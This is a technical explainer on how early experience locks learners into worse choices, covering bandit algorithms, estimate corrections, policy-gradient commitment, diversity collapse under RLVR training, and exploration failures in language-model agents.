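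Choosing α and β this way requires knowing the true success rates. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that needs only the number of rounds in advance. It estimates the success rates as it goes and recalculates α and β whenever the play count of its most-used option doubles. Another version doesn't need the number of rounds either.

They compared these rules with 13 others on problems with two or five options and 600 to 1,600 rounds per option. They drew the success rates either evenly between 0.01 and 0.99 or from a distribution that puts them closer together. Each result is an average over 100 problems, with 5,000 runs per problem. The table shows the mean regret with 600 rounds per option.

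| Rule | 2 options, evenly drawn rates | 2 options, closer rates | 5 options, evenly drawn rates | 5 options, closer rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised greedy, number of rounds known | 4.11 | 7.21 | 17.2 | 32.3 |
| Information-directed sampling | 4.75 | 7.93 | 19.5 | 34.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.04 | 9.62 | 24.1 | 46.7 |
| UCB1 | 21.4 | 22.8 | 114 | 133 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 23.4 | 15.2 | 113 | 73.5 |
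| ε-greedy, ε = 1/t | 18.6 | 27.3 | 90.6 | 141 |
| Greedy | 42.5 | 43.1 | 132 | 197 |

*Information-directed sampling* chooses options by weighing the expected loss of reward in a round against the expected gain in information about which option is best. It performed best among the established rules in many of the tests, but it is slow to compute. On the problems in the first column, it took 6,211 seconds per problem, compared with 2.8 for regularised greedy and 2.0 for Thompson sampling.

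Regularised greedy had the lowest regret in all 24 settings among the rules that did not know the true success rates. Its advantage over the best established rule averaged 13.5%. But in three of the settings with five options and closer rates, information-directed sampling did not finish within the 24-hour limit, so the comparison there is with a weaker rule. Without those three settings, the average advantage is 12.4%.

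Reducing ε as 1/t helped ε-greedy when success rates were usually far apart. It hurt when they were close, because a learner then needs more tries to discover its mistake.

The results give good reason to tolerate some lock-in during a product launch or a clinical trial of fixed length. They do not apply to a system that runs indefinitely with fixed α and β, because its lock-in term keeps growing. The comparison also uses average regret, which treats a small loss in every run as equal to a large loss in a few runs. A hospital that must choose one treatment permanently may care more about how often the worse one is chosen.

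### Feedback that needs no exploration

Exploration has drawbacks that regret does not measure. Slivkins and colleagues point out that it burdens today's users for the benefit of later ones and makes a system more complex to build. It may also be impossible. For example, a shop cannot force its customers to try new products.

The alternative that loses the least is to observe the payoffs of the options the learner rejected. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of an investor who buys one stock a day but sees how every stock performed. In the example with A and B, a greedy learner that sees both payoffs in every round still prefers B after the unlucky start, but A overtakes B after about 20 more rounds on average. Averaged over all starts, this learner loses about 2.5 points in total, however long it plays.

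Partial feedback about untried options may not include the information an agent needs to correct its error. A customer who buys an app at €8 would also have bought it at €6, and one who refuses would also have refused at €10. A seller who has settled on €8 therefore learns something about demand at €6 and €10. But it doesn't learn how many of its buyers would have paid €10, which it needs to know to discover that €8 is too low.

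Variation in the situations an agent faces can also replace deliberate exploration, as on a news site whose articles differ from one visitor to the next. But Slivkins and colleagues cite large-scale experiments in which greedy learning, which never explores deliberately, did well in some settings and failed in others.

### Correcting the estimates

Analysts can also correct biased averages after collecting the data. *Inverse-probability weighting* divides each reward by the learner's probability of choosing that option in that round. Rounds in which the learner chose another option count as 0, and the estimate is the average over all rounds.

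Suppose a learner tries A once, and A's true success rate is 0.6. In the second round, the learner plays A again with probability 0.95 if the first try succeeded and 0.05 if it failed.

| First try of A | Second round | Probability | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | A succeeds | 34.2% | 1 | 1.03 |
| Success | A fails | 22.8% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Success | Learner plays B | 3.0% | 1 | 0.5 |
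| Failure | A succeeds | 1.2% | 0.5 | 10 |
| Failure | A fails | 0.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | Learner plays B | 38.0% | 0 | 0 |

The plain average has an expected value of 0.492, which is too low, while the weighted estimate has an expected value of exactly 0.6. In the fourth row, the success in the second round counts as 1/0.05 = 20 because it stands in for all the rounds in which the learner would have skipped A after a failure. Averaging this 20 with the first round's 0 gives an estimate of 10.

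Weighting removes the bias only because a few runs give an estimate of 10, which is impossible for a success rate. Those runs contribute 0.12 to the expected value of 0.6, while most runs that begin with a failure still give an estimate of 0. The mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) is 1.26, about six times the 0.20 for the plain average. In simulations with ε-greedy, Nie and colleagues found that weighting made this error 2.4 to 4 times as large as it was for the plain average.

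Weighting cannot help if the learner has no chance of choosing the option. If the learner is greedy and so never returns to A after a failure, the fourth row disappears and the expected estimate is 0.48 instead of 0.6. The missing 0.12 came from the rare returns to A. A larger weight cannot restore it, because there are no rewards to multiply. Standard weighting does not suit UCB1 either, because UCB1 makes no random choices, so its probability of choosing a given option in each round is either 0 or 1.

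Nie and colleagues tested two other corrections. In *data splitting*, the learner takes two samples each time it chooses an option, using one to guide later choices and the other only to estimate the option's value. This removes the bias but leaves half the data for each purpose, and in short runs the mean squared error was 1% to 35% larger than for plain averages. With a greedy learner, the error after 1,000 rounds was still about 90% of that for plain averages, because an abandoned option has too few samples for either purpose.

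The *conditional likelihood* method estimates the true averages by finding the values that best explain both the rewards and the learner's choices. In short runs, it removed 82% to 98% of the bias and reduced the mean squared error in every case, by 1% to 60%. However, analysts must know the sampling rule, and the learner must add random noise to its scores while it collects the data. With the amount of noise in these experiments, a greedy learner whose estimates were 1 and 0.75 would pick the option with the higher estimate only 56% of the time. This extra exploration probably accounts for much of the improvement over 1,000 rounds, where the error fell by about 99%.

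### When a dropped option improves

So far, each option's average reward has stayed the same. If it can change, even a learner that was right to drop an option can make a permanent error.

Suppose A succeeds at a rate of 0.6 and B at 0.5, and a learner that has played both for 10,000 rounds rightly prefers A. B's rate then rises to 0.9. A learner that has stopped trying B never notices and loses 0.3 points a round. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 has tried B about 500 times by then and has lost about 50 points by exploring. Its average for B must climb from 0.5 to above 0.6 before it switches, which takes about 167 more tries, or 3,300 rounds. If B stays at 0.9 for 10,000 rounds after the change, switching gains the learner about 1,900 points.

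The old results cause most of the delay. If the learner instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, three tries of B are enough on average, which takes about 60 rounds. But this estimate is only about as precise as an average of 19 results. Its typical error of 0.11 is larger than the original gap between A and B, so the learner would often have preferred B while B was still worse.

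UCB1 needs few tries to detect the change, because its bonus has already brought B's score level with A's, and good results then push B's score higher. Its weakness is instead that it tries B less and less often, about once in 30 rounds after 10,000 rounds and about once in 3,000 after a million. Exploring this rarely is efficient when nothing changes, but it can make a rule slow to detect a change.

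*Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) combines Thompson sampling with a method that estimates when the rewards last changed. The learner can then rely on a long record while conditions are stable and discount it after a change. If all options change together, unusual results from A also give the learner a reason to try B again. But if only B improves, the learner can detect this only if it still tries B from time to time.

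## Does early experience fix the course of reinforcement learning?

Early experience can have a lasting effect on a reinforcement learning agent in at least three ways. A neural network can overfit its first data and then learn poorly from later data. A policy can commit so strongly to the actions it happened to try first that it never samples a better one. A language model that learns from checked answers can settle on one way of solving a problem and lose the others.

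Of the three, commitment to early actions is closest to the hot stove effect, because the learner stops collecting the data that would correct its mistake. The two are the same when an unlucky reward drives the policy away from a good action. An overfitted network, however, may already have the data it needs to correct itself. A model that keeps only one of several correct answers has made no error, although it may later need an answer it has lost.

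### Networks that overfit their first data

Many agents store their experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it repeatedly. The *replay ratio* is the number of training updates per step in the environment. A high ratio lets the agent learn more from each step, but it also makes the agent train heavily on its first few samples. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term *primacy bias* for the resulting tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

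Researchers first produced the problem in an extreme form while training an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. Once the agent had collected 100 data points, they updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone and then resumed normal training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million more steps.

This result does not show whether the networks or the data were at fault, because an agent that performs badly also collects poor data. In a second experiment, an agent with nine updates per step performed poorly on the same task. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its stored data to a new agent with the same settings but fresh networks. The new agent improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. It also collected its own data, so the old data alone may not have been enough, but the old networks were clearly an obstacle.

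The same test would give a different result for a learner with the hot stove effect. Suppose its buffer holds a single payout of 2 from a machine that averages 6, and hundreds of payouts of 5 from another machine. A fresh network trained on this buffer would also prefer the second machine. Training a fresh learner on the same data is therefore a practical way to tell whether a wrong preference comes from an overfitted network or from missing evidence.

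As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of an agent's network layers to random values but kept the replay buffer. The scores in the table are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

| Agent and tasks | What they reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
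| SAC, simulated robots | All layers, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | Last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

The gains from resets range from 26% to 34%. Each score uses the best settings found for that agent, so the comparison does not depend on a badly tuned baseline. The evidence is weakest for SAC, whose 95% confidence intervals overlap (389 to 609 without resets, 549 to 753 with them).

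Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps, because the agent could relearn from its buffer. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful. Resets made little difference on a task that the agent already learned reliably.

Researchers use the term *loss of plasticity* for the wider problem of networks getting worse at learning from new data. The 2022 experiments used small networks that trained many times on the same stored steps. In the language-model experiments described below, the model writes new attempts for each round of training instead of repeatedly reusing a small stock of early ones.

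### Committing to the first action

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In the simplest case, each action has a score, called a *logit*, and *softmax* makes its probability proportional to e raised to that score. The learner raises an action's logit when the action earns a positive reward, so even a poor action becomes more likely each time it earns one.

Suppose action A always pays 2 and action B always pays 1. The learner starts with equal probabilities and uses a step size of 1. Two common rules differ in how much they move the logits:

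- The *plain gradient* raises the sampled action's logit by its reward times the probability of not choosing that action. It lowers every other logit by the reward times that action's own probability.
- The *natural gradient* raises the sampled action's logit by its reward divided by its probability, which compensates for how rarely the learner tries unlikely actions.

The plain gradient takes smaller steps as an action becomes more certain, but the natural gradient's steps do not shrink below the size of the reward. The table shows what happens in runs that have chosen B in every round so far.

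| Rounds so far, all on B | Natural gradient: share of runs | Natural gradient: chance of A next | Plain gradient: share of runs | Plain gradient: chance of A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 50% | 27% |
| 10 | 41% | 0.001% | 17% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 41% | practically 0 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 41% | practically 0 | 1.7% | 0.05% |

With the natural gradient, 41% of runs choose B in the first round and never try A. Another 1% start with A but later choose B when its probability is very small. Dividing by that probability makes the step so large that these runs stay on B too. With the plain gradient, every run that starts on B eventually tries A, although this may take a long time.

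Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, simulated an equivalent problem with the natural gradient. They ran it 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that settled on the worse action rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

These learners are locked in, but this differs from the hot stove effect as Denrell and March described it, because the rewards contain no noise and A never gave a disappointing reward. Chance enters only through which action the learner draws. The learner begins with an even chance of choosing either action, but its own updates then lead it to sample A too little.

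### How fast is too fast?

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, introduced a measure of how quickly a rule commits. Imagine that the learner samples the same action a in every round. The *committal rate* describes how fast the probability of all the other actions shrinks:

κ(a) = the supremum of all α ≥ 0 for which t^α × [1 − πₜ(a)] stays bounded as t grows

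Here πₜ(a) is the probability of action a in round t, and the supremum is the upper limit of the values that qualify. In the example, under the plain gradient, A's probability is about 1/(2t) after t rounds on B, so the committal rate is 1. Under the natural gradient, A's probability shrinks exponentially, so the rate is infinite.

Mei and colleagues prove that if the rate is above 1 for any worse action, the learner has a positive chance of never reaching the best one. The threshold is 1 because escape depends on the sum of the chances of escape over all future rounds. If the chance in each round shrinks like 1/t², that sum is finite, and the learner may never escape. If it shrinks like 1/t, the sum grows without limit, so a learner that keeps choosing B is certain to draw A eventually.

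A low rate is necessary but not sufficient. A learner that never changes its policy has a committal rate of 0 and learns nothing.

Mei and colleagues prove that the plain softmax gradient *converges in probability*, which means the share of runs that fall short of the best reward by any given amount tends to zero. They also describe the convergence as almost sure, a stronger claim than their theorem, under which practically every run settles on the best action for good. Their results assume positive rewards without noise.

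Sampling reverses the ranking of the two rules. If a learner could calculate the exact average update over all actions, the natural gradient would approach the best policy exponentially fast, while the plain gradient's shortfall would shrink only like 1/t. Mei and colleagues show that this reflects a broader trade-off between speed and safety. Under their conditions, a rule that commits to some worse action as fast as to the best one can converge faster than 1/t only if some runs end on a wrong action.

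They suggest that this explains why popular methods such as PPO, which builds on the natural gradient, can succeed with one random seed and fail with another. This is plausible but incomplete, because PPO also limits the size of each policy change, which the theorems do not cover. Running several copies and keeping the best one reduces the risk. In the example, five independent natural-gradient runs would all end on B only 1.3% of the time.

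### Why the baseline matters

Developers usually subtract a number called a *baseline* from each reward before the update. This leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates less variable. It can also change which actions the learner reinforces. With a baseline of 1.5 in the example, A's reward of 2 counts as +0.5 and B's reward of 1 counts as −0.5. Trying either action now makes A, the better one, more likely.

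Chung and colleagues showed that the choice of baseline affects learning separately from its effect on variance. For any policy, one baseline gives the least variable updates, and baselines an equal distance above and below it produce the same variance. Any difference in learning between such a pair must therefore have another cause. Chung and colleagues compared one such pair on a problem with three actions that pay 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the best action only 0.6% of the time.

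Some of the 15 natural-gradient runs with the lower baseline settled on the action with a reward of 0.7, whereas all 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action. Some runs also failed with the minimum-variance baseline itself. When that baseline is below 0.7, as it can be, the second-best action still gets a positive score each time the learner tries it. Chung and colleagues prove that in some problems the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a permanent error while a baseline with higher variance always leads to the best action.

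They also prove that the learner converges in probability to the best policy if it samples every action with a large enough probability in every round. ε-greedy gives the same protection in a bandit problem.

The hot stove effect proper appears when rewards are noisy. Suppose action A gives a reward of 3 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 1.5, while action B always gives 1. The baseline is the average reward the policy currently expects, which is 1.25 if both actions start out equally likely. If the learner tries A and gets 0, the natural gradient lowers A's logit by 1.25/0.5 = 2.5. A's probability falls from 50% to 7.6%, so the learner is much less likely to try the better action again.

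With this baseline, A can also recover. As long as A has any chance of being chosen, the expected reward is slightly above 1, so each reward of 1 from B counts as slightly negative and probability slowly returns to A. However, if A gives 0 again before it has recovered, the learner divides by 7.6% and lowers A's logit by almost 14, which leaves A with a probability of about one in ten million.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural gradient can avoid this trap, even with noisy rewards, if it uses the expected reward as its baseline and takes smaller steps when it samples less likely actions. The policy then converges to the best action almost surely, with a shortfall in expected reward that shrinks like 1/t. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, which keeps the best action's probability from vanishing. Lower variance cannot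 explain the result, because the variance of the gradient estimate is unbounded with or without the baseline.

The guarantee is hard to apply directly because both the baseline and the step size depend on the true average rewards, which a real learner does not know. If the learner estimates them from its own samples, adaptive sampling can bias the estimates.

### One correct answer among several

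A related problem arises in language models trained with RLVR when a question has several correct solutions. *GRPO*, a common RLVR algorithm, has the model write a group of attempts at each problem, often 8 or 16. It then gives each attempt an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

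All correct attempts in a group receive the same advantage, whatever method they use. The RLVR objective depends only on the total probability of a correct answer, so a model that uses one valid proof every time scores the same as a model that divides its attempts evenly among three.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, tested how GRPO behaves given this freedom. Their toy model chose among 20 outputs, each with its own logit, and three of the outputs were correct. They trained it for 300 steps, with five runs from each of three starting points.

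| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Which output came to dominate |
|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The initial leader in all 5 runs |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The initial leader in all 5 runs |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | One output in 3 runs and each of the others in 1 run |

The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout. Lochab and colleagues measured variety by *entropy*, which is highest when the three correct outputs are equally likely. With the most uneven start, entropy fell to 16% of its maximum, and with the milder one it fell to 32%. If the two less likely correct outputs were equally likely, the dominant one would have about 96% of the total probability of a correct output in the first case and 91% in the second.

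### Do small leads grow or drift?

Lochab and colleagues conclude that GRPO amplifies small initial leads, but Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, conclude that it preserves the ratios between correct answers, apart from random drift. In both analyses, GRPO gives equally correct answers the same advantage, so the disagreement must come from how each one turns advantages into new probabilities.

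Take two correct answers with probabilities p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.2, and let A⁺ be the advantage of a correct attempt. Lochab and colleagues assume plain gradient steps on separate logits. An answer that makes up 40% of the attempts receives its advantage twice as often as one that makes up 20%. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the terms that would lower the other logits cancel. With step size η, the average change per attempt is

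change in logit of answer i = η × A⁺ × pᵢ

The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so

change in ln(p₁/p₂) = η × A⁺ × (p₁ − p₂)

This is positive whenever answer 1 is ahead, so its lead keeps growing. Under these dynamics, by the time e raised to the first logit has grown tenfold, e raised to the second has grown only 1.8 times, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11.

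Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume a *replicator equation*, which biologists use to describe how types spread in a population:

rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ × (fitness of answer i − average fitness)

Dividing by pᵢ gives the growth rate of each answer. Two equally correct answers have the same fitness under GRPO, so

rate of change of ln(p₁/p₂) = fitness of answer 1 − fitness of answer 2 = 0

If answer 1 grows from 40% to 44%, answer 2 grows from 20% to 22%, and the ratio remains 2.

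The replicator equation describes the average path of the natural gradient, which divides each update by the answer's probability and so cancels the advantage a common answer gets from appearing more often. The two conclusions therefore differ because they assume different update rules, not because they interpret GRPO's rewards differently. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar do find self-reinforcing leads in STaR, a method that trains a model on its own correct solutions. The growth rate they derive for STaR depends on p₁ − p₂, as it does in the softmax calculation for GRPO.

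Both accounts predict that variety will decline, but they differ on which answer survives. Under pure drift, an answer's chance of taking over equals its initial share of the total probability on correct answers. If the answers start at 4:2:1, the leader would win 57% of runs and would win all five runs about 6% of the time. If they start at 1.5:1.2:1, it would win all five about 1% of the time. The toy results fit amplification much better, which is unsurprising because the toy model has the separate logits that the amplification argument assumes.

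Neither calculation describes a language model exactly, because a language model has no separate logit for each complete solution. Its solutions share parameters, so reinforcing one also changes the probability of others. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports measurements showing that an update on one solution usually strengthens others that use the same method much more than solutions that use a different one.

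Varying the number of attempts per problem could help show whether random drift or an average tendency for leads to grow matters more. Four times as many attempts would halve the size of the random changes in each update, which would slow the drift but not remove the tendency for leads to grow.

### Lost variety and lost answers

Losing one of three valid proofs does no harm if either remaining proof always works, but it matters if the model can no longer solve a problem it could solve before. Researchers check for lost abilities by comparing *pass@1*, the share of problems a model solves on a single attempt, with *pass@k*, the share it solves at least once in k attempts.

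Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 7,500 maths problems. The model went through the problems 20 times, making eight attempts at each problem on each pass. Between the 5th and 20th passes, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks (the share of problems solved in a single attempt) rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

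This decline is the net result of gains and losses. Yuan and colleagues tracked the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, mostly early on, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable.

The original model could fail a problem 256 times and still be capable of solving it. If its chance of success is 0.2% per attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time. Some of the apparent gains and losses could therefore be luck.

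A second experiment provides stronger evidence that RLVR can extend what a model solves. Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's eight current attempts had all failed, and this raised pass@256 above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the decline was larger when the model already solved the training problems more often.

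They attribute this to how quickly pass@256 saturates. A problem with a success rate of one in eight is practically certain to be solved in 256 attempts, so further training on it cannot improve pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. As training went on, the share of problems solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the effort went into problems from which the model had little left to learn.

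When all eight attempts fail, a method that penalises every wrong attempt shifts probability from those attempts to other responses. A high baseline has a similar effect in the two-action example. Standard GRPO cannot learn from a group in which every attempt fails, because all the advantages are zero.

A model may not produce a correct solution again once that solution has become rare. If its probability is 0.1%, it has only a 15% chance of appearing in the 160 attempts that the model makes at each problem over 20 passes. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible once an answer's probability is far below one divided by the group size. In practice, recovery is unlikely but possible, because the model may still sample the solution, and training on similar problems can also make it more common.

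RLVR can also entrench wrong solutions. *The Past Is Not Past* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that repeat the same mistake in slightly different words throughout training. This differs from the hot stove effect because the model keeps returning to something that fails instead of avoiding it. A partial explanation is that GRPO gives every attempt at a problem zero advantage when all of them fail, so a problem the model always gets wrong produces no correction.

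Huang and colleagues report a more severe outcome, in which accuracy on a competition maths test rose and then fell abruptly late in training under GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the fall. A measure of how similarly the model's attempts affected its outputs rose before accuracy fell, which fits their view that the model had lost most of its distinct methods.

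They also prove that a fixed penalty cannot always preserve several methods, but the result depends on one method earning more reward than the others. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the original ratio of two methods' probabilities by e^(reward gap/β). If β is 0.01 and one method earns 0.1 more on average, that factor is about 22,000. If both methods earn the same reward, the factor is 1 and the ratio stays the same, so the theorem does not explain why a model would abandon one of two equally good methods.

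### Keeping several solutions available

A common way to preserve variety is to add an *entropy bonus*, a reward for spreading probability over many outputs. The bonus applies to wrong outputs as well as correct ones, so in the toy problem a larger bonus kept the correct outputs more balanced but also made wrong outputs more likely. When every attempt in a group is correct, GRPO's signal disappears and only the bonus remains, which can push the model towards mistakes. Lochab and colleagues tested the bonus on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the best setting raised average pass@64 by only 0.19 points.

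Their own method, UCPO, shifts credit from common correct attempts to rare ones without changing the total. A setting τ controls how much of the credit they split evenly among different answers. With τ = 0.2, which they used for language models, four fifths of the credit is still divided in proportion to how often each answer appears. By the softmax calculation above, a lead would then grow a fifth more slowly but would not shrink. Higher values of τ kept the answers more balanced in the toy problem.

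Yuan and colleagues' method, BBG, estimates how much each problem could still add to pass@k and skips training on those that could add very little. Stopping training early also helps. With a version of RLVR that gives less weight to correct attempts, stopping after 5 passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on one benchmark from 73.7% to 77.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%.

Mesh Learning, a method from Huang and colleagues, gives the model four suggested approaches to each training problem and discourages any of them from growing faster than the rest. The suggestions alone brought little or no improvement, so the balancing appears essential.

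Liu and colleagues' method, MEDS, penalizes repeated mistakes. It records past wrong attempts at each problem and groups those with similar internal activity in the model. A wrong attempt loses more reward if it belongs to a larger group, up to a fixed limit. Training therefore pushes the model to try something new even when all its attempts fail.

The table compares each method with an alternative from the same study.

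| Method | Model and test | Compared with | Single attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCPO | Qwen2.5-7B, five maths benchmarks | GRPO | 34.1% → 33.9% | 68.4% → 73.2% (64 attempts) |
| BBG | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | The same training without BBG | 38.2% → 37.1% | 74.6% → 78.5% (256 attempts) |
| Mesh Learning | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2026 | Best other RLVR method | 43.3% → 56.7% | up 32.6 points (128 attempts) |
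| MEDS | Qwen3-8B, five maths benchmarks | DAPO | 63.1% → 66.7% | 80.2% → 84.6% (128 attempts) |

UCPO and BBG improve results over many attempts but slightly lower single-attempt accuracy. The drop can be larger, as on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where UCPO lowered average pass@1 from 41.8% to 39.7%. Mesh Learning and MEDS improved both measures in these tests. These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, benchmarks and comparisons differ.

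On OlympiadBench, BBG's 78.5% only matched the model's score before any RLVR, so BBG prevented a net loss but didn't increase the share of problems the model could solve. On AIME 2025, BBG raised pass@256 from the original model's 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems solved out of 30.

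## Do language-model agents commit too early?

A language-model agent can learn from experience while its weights stay fixed. Its prompt contains a record of its past choices and their outcomes, which the model reads before each new choice. The hot stove effect can still occur, because the record gains no new outcomes for an option the agent has stopped choosing.

Researchers test for early commitment by counting *suffix failures*. A run has a suffix failure at round t if the agent never chooses the best option from round t until the run ends. Runs with language models are slow and expensive, so they rarely last more than a few hundred rounds. In runs this short, luck can hide the difference in total reward between a good agent and a bad one, but a long stretch without the best option is easy to see. A suffix failure does not prove lock-in, because the agent might have gone back to the best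 option if the run had continued.

In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. One paid out with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. GPT-4 played 20 runs of 500 rounds with the simplest prompt, and abandoned the best button in more than 60% of them. A greedy learner would do so in at least 38% of runs. Some other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often. Only GPT-4 did well, and only when the prompt hinted at exploring, listed each button's average and left room for reasoning.

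The wording of the goal also mattered for models of that period. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5. The models often settled early on a worse arm when the prompt told them to pull the best arm, and explored better when it told them to find out which arm was best. Even with the second prompt, GPT-4 struggled when two arms' success rates differed by only 0.2.

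### Choosing between two peers

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* The agent receives simple arithmetic questions, such as 24 × 3, and must pass each one to peer A or peer B. Peer A answers correctly with probability 0.6 and peer B with probability 0.5. Before each choice, the prompt lists how often the agent has asked each peer and how often that peer was right. It also includes a note that a peer with very few attempts may be underexplored.

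Each model played 30 runs of 50 rounds. In most runs, the agent settled on one peer within the first few rounds, sometimes the worse one, and chose it almost every time after that. UCB, the rule that adds an exploration bonus to each average, moved gradually towards peer A. When Choi and colleagues varied A's success rate, GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models but still often stayed with one peer.

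Choi and colleagues call this premature commitment. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses the same phrase for a different problem, in which an agent settles on one reading of a task and ignores later evidence against it.

At these success rates, a greedy learner ends up on the worse option in 34% to 38% of runs, or about 11 in 30, though a count from 6 to 16 would be unsurprising by chance. Thirty runs are therefore enough to show that the models behave more like a greedy learner than like UCB, but too few to show that they do worse than a greedy learner.

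The task is also hard. Even an agent that asked each peer 25 times would find the worse one ahead in about one run in five. Choosing the worse peer also has little effect on reward, since asking B every time gives only five fewer correct answers over 50 rounds. The clearest sign of poor exploration is how soon the agents stop comparing the two peers.

Bad luck may not be the only reason language-model agents commit too early. When peer A's success rate was 0.1 and peer B's was 0.5, Qwen2.5-7B frequently gave A nearly all the questions. A greedy learner that had tried both peers once would end up on A in only about one run in eight. Choi and colleagues attribute Qwen's behaviour to an overreaction to noisy early results. Alternatively, Qwen may often have begun with A because of a starting preference and never tried B. If the prompt shows an untried peer as 0% correct, one success is enough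 to make A look better permanently.

A model may also give too little weight to the failures it observes. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) fitted a simple learning rule to models' choices and found that the models learned more from results that confirmed a choice than from results that counted against it. This bias would keep an agent relying on a failing peer even after several bad answers.

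### Knowing the rule and applying it

An agent may fail to explore because it does not think to, or because it cannot work out when to explore. Choi and colleagues separated these explanations by having Qwen2.5-7B choose between two peers with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. They counted a run as locked in if the agent chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| How the agent chose | Runs locked in on the worse peer |
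|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 50% |
| Prompt with the UCB formula, scores worked out by the model | 23.3% |
| Prompt with UCB scores from a calculator | 0% |
| UCB without a language model | 0% |

A greedy learner would end up on the worse peer in roughly 30% of runs. The percentages suggest that each figure comes from 30 runs. If so, a greedy learner would reach 50% only about 2% of the time, so the ordinary prompt did worse than a greedy learner would. The formula alone brought Qwen to about the greedy level. With the calculator, no run ended on the worse peer, although zero failures in 30 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

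Choi and colleagues also report that regret was highest with the ordinary prompt, at 20.0, and fell to 9.9 with the calculator. These figures must be in a different unit or come from longer runs, since choosing the worse peer in all 50 rounds would lose only 10 points.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found a similar gap. Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces and acted on it, but their next choices stayed close to earlier ones. How strongly a model intended to explore did not correlate with how novel or rare its next choice was. The correlation became positive once the model had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

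### Exploration in a group of agents

In Choi and colleagues' larger experiments, each agent in a group chose another agent to consult, then revised its answer to a question. One version prompted the agents to balance exploration and exploitation. Another, called MACE, selected the peer instead of leaving the choice to the language model. It predicted each peer's usefulness from features such as the peer's past success and how far the peer's answer differed from the agent's own, then added an exploration bonus.

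One test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two passages. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held one passage, and only two of the passages were useful. The passages moved to different agents for every question, so the best peer to ask kept changing. The prompted agents still tended to keep asking the same peer, and their regret was higher than if they had chosen peers at random.

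The other tests used a mixed group of GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5 consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions. The table shows the group's average accuracy after three rounds of consultation. MACE learned during the first half of each test and kept its settings fixed during the second.

| Test | MACE | Prompted to explore | Random peer | Fixed neighbour |
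|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, first half | 54.0% | 43.4% | 47.5% | 46.0% |
| GPQA, second half | 57.6% | 46.0% | 43.9% | 45.2% |
| Math500, first half | 64.5% | 61.8% | 56.1% | 59.9% |
| Math500, second half | 68.3% | 60.3% | 57.6% | 54.2% |

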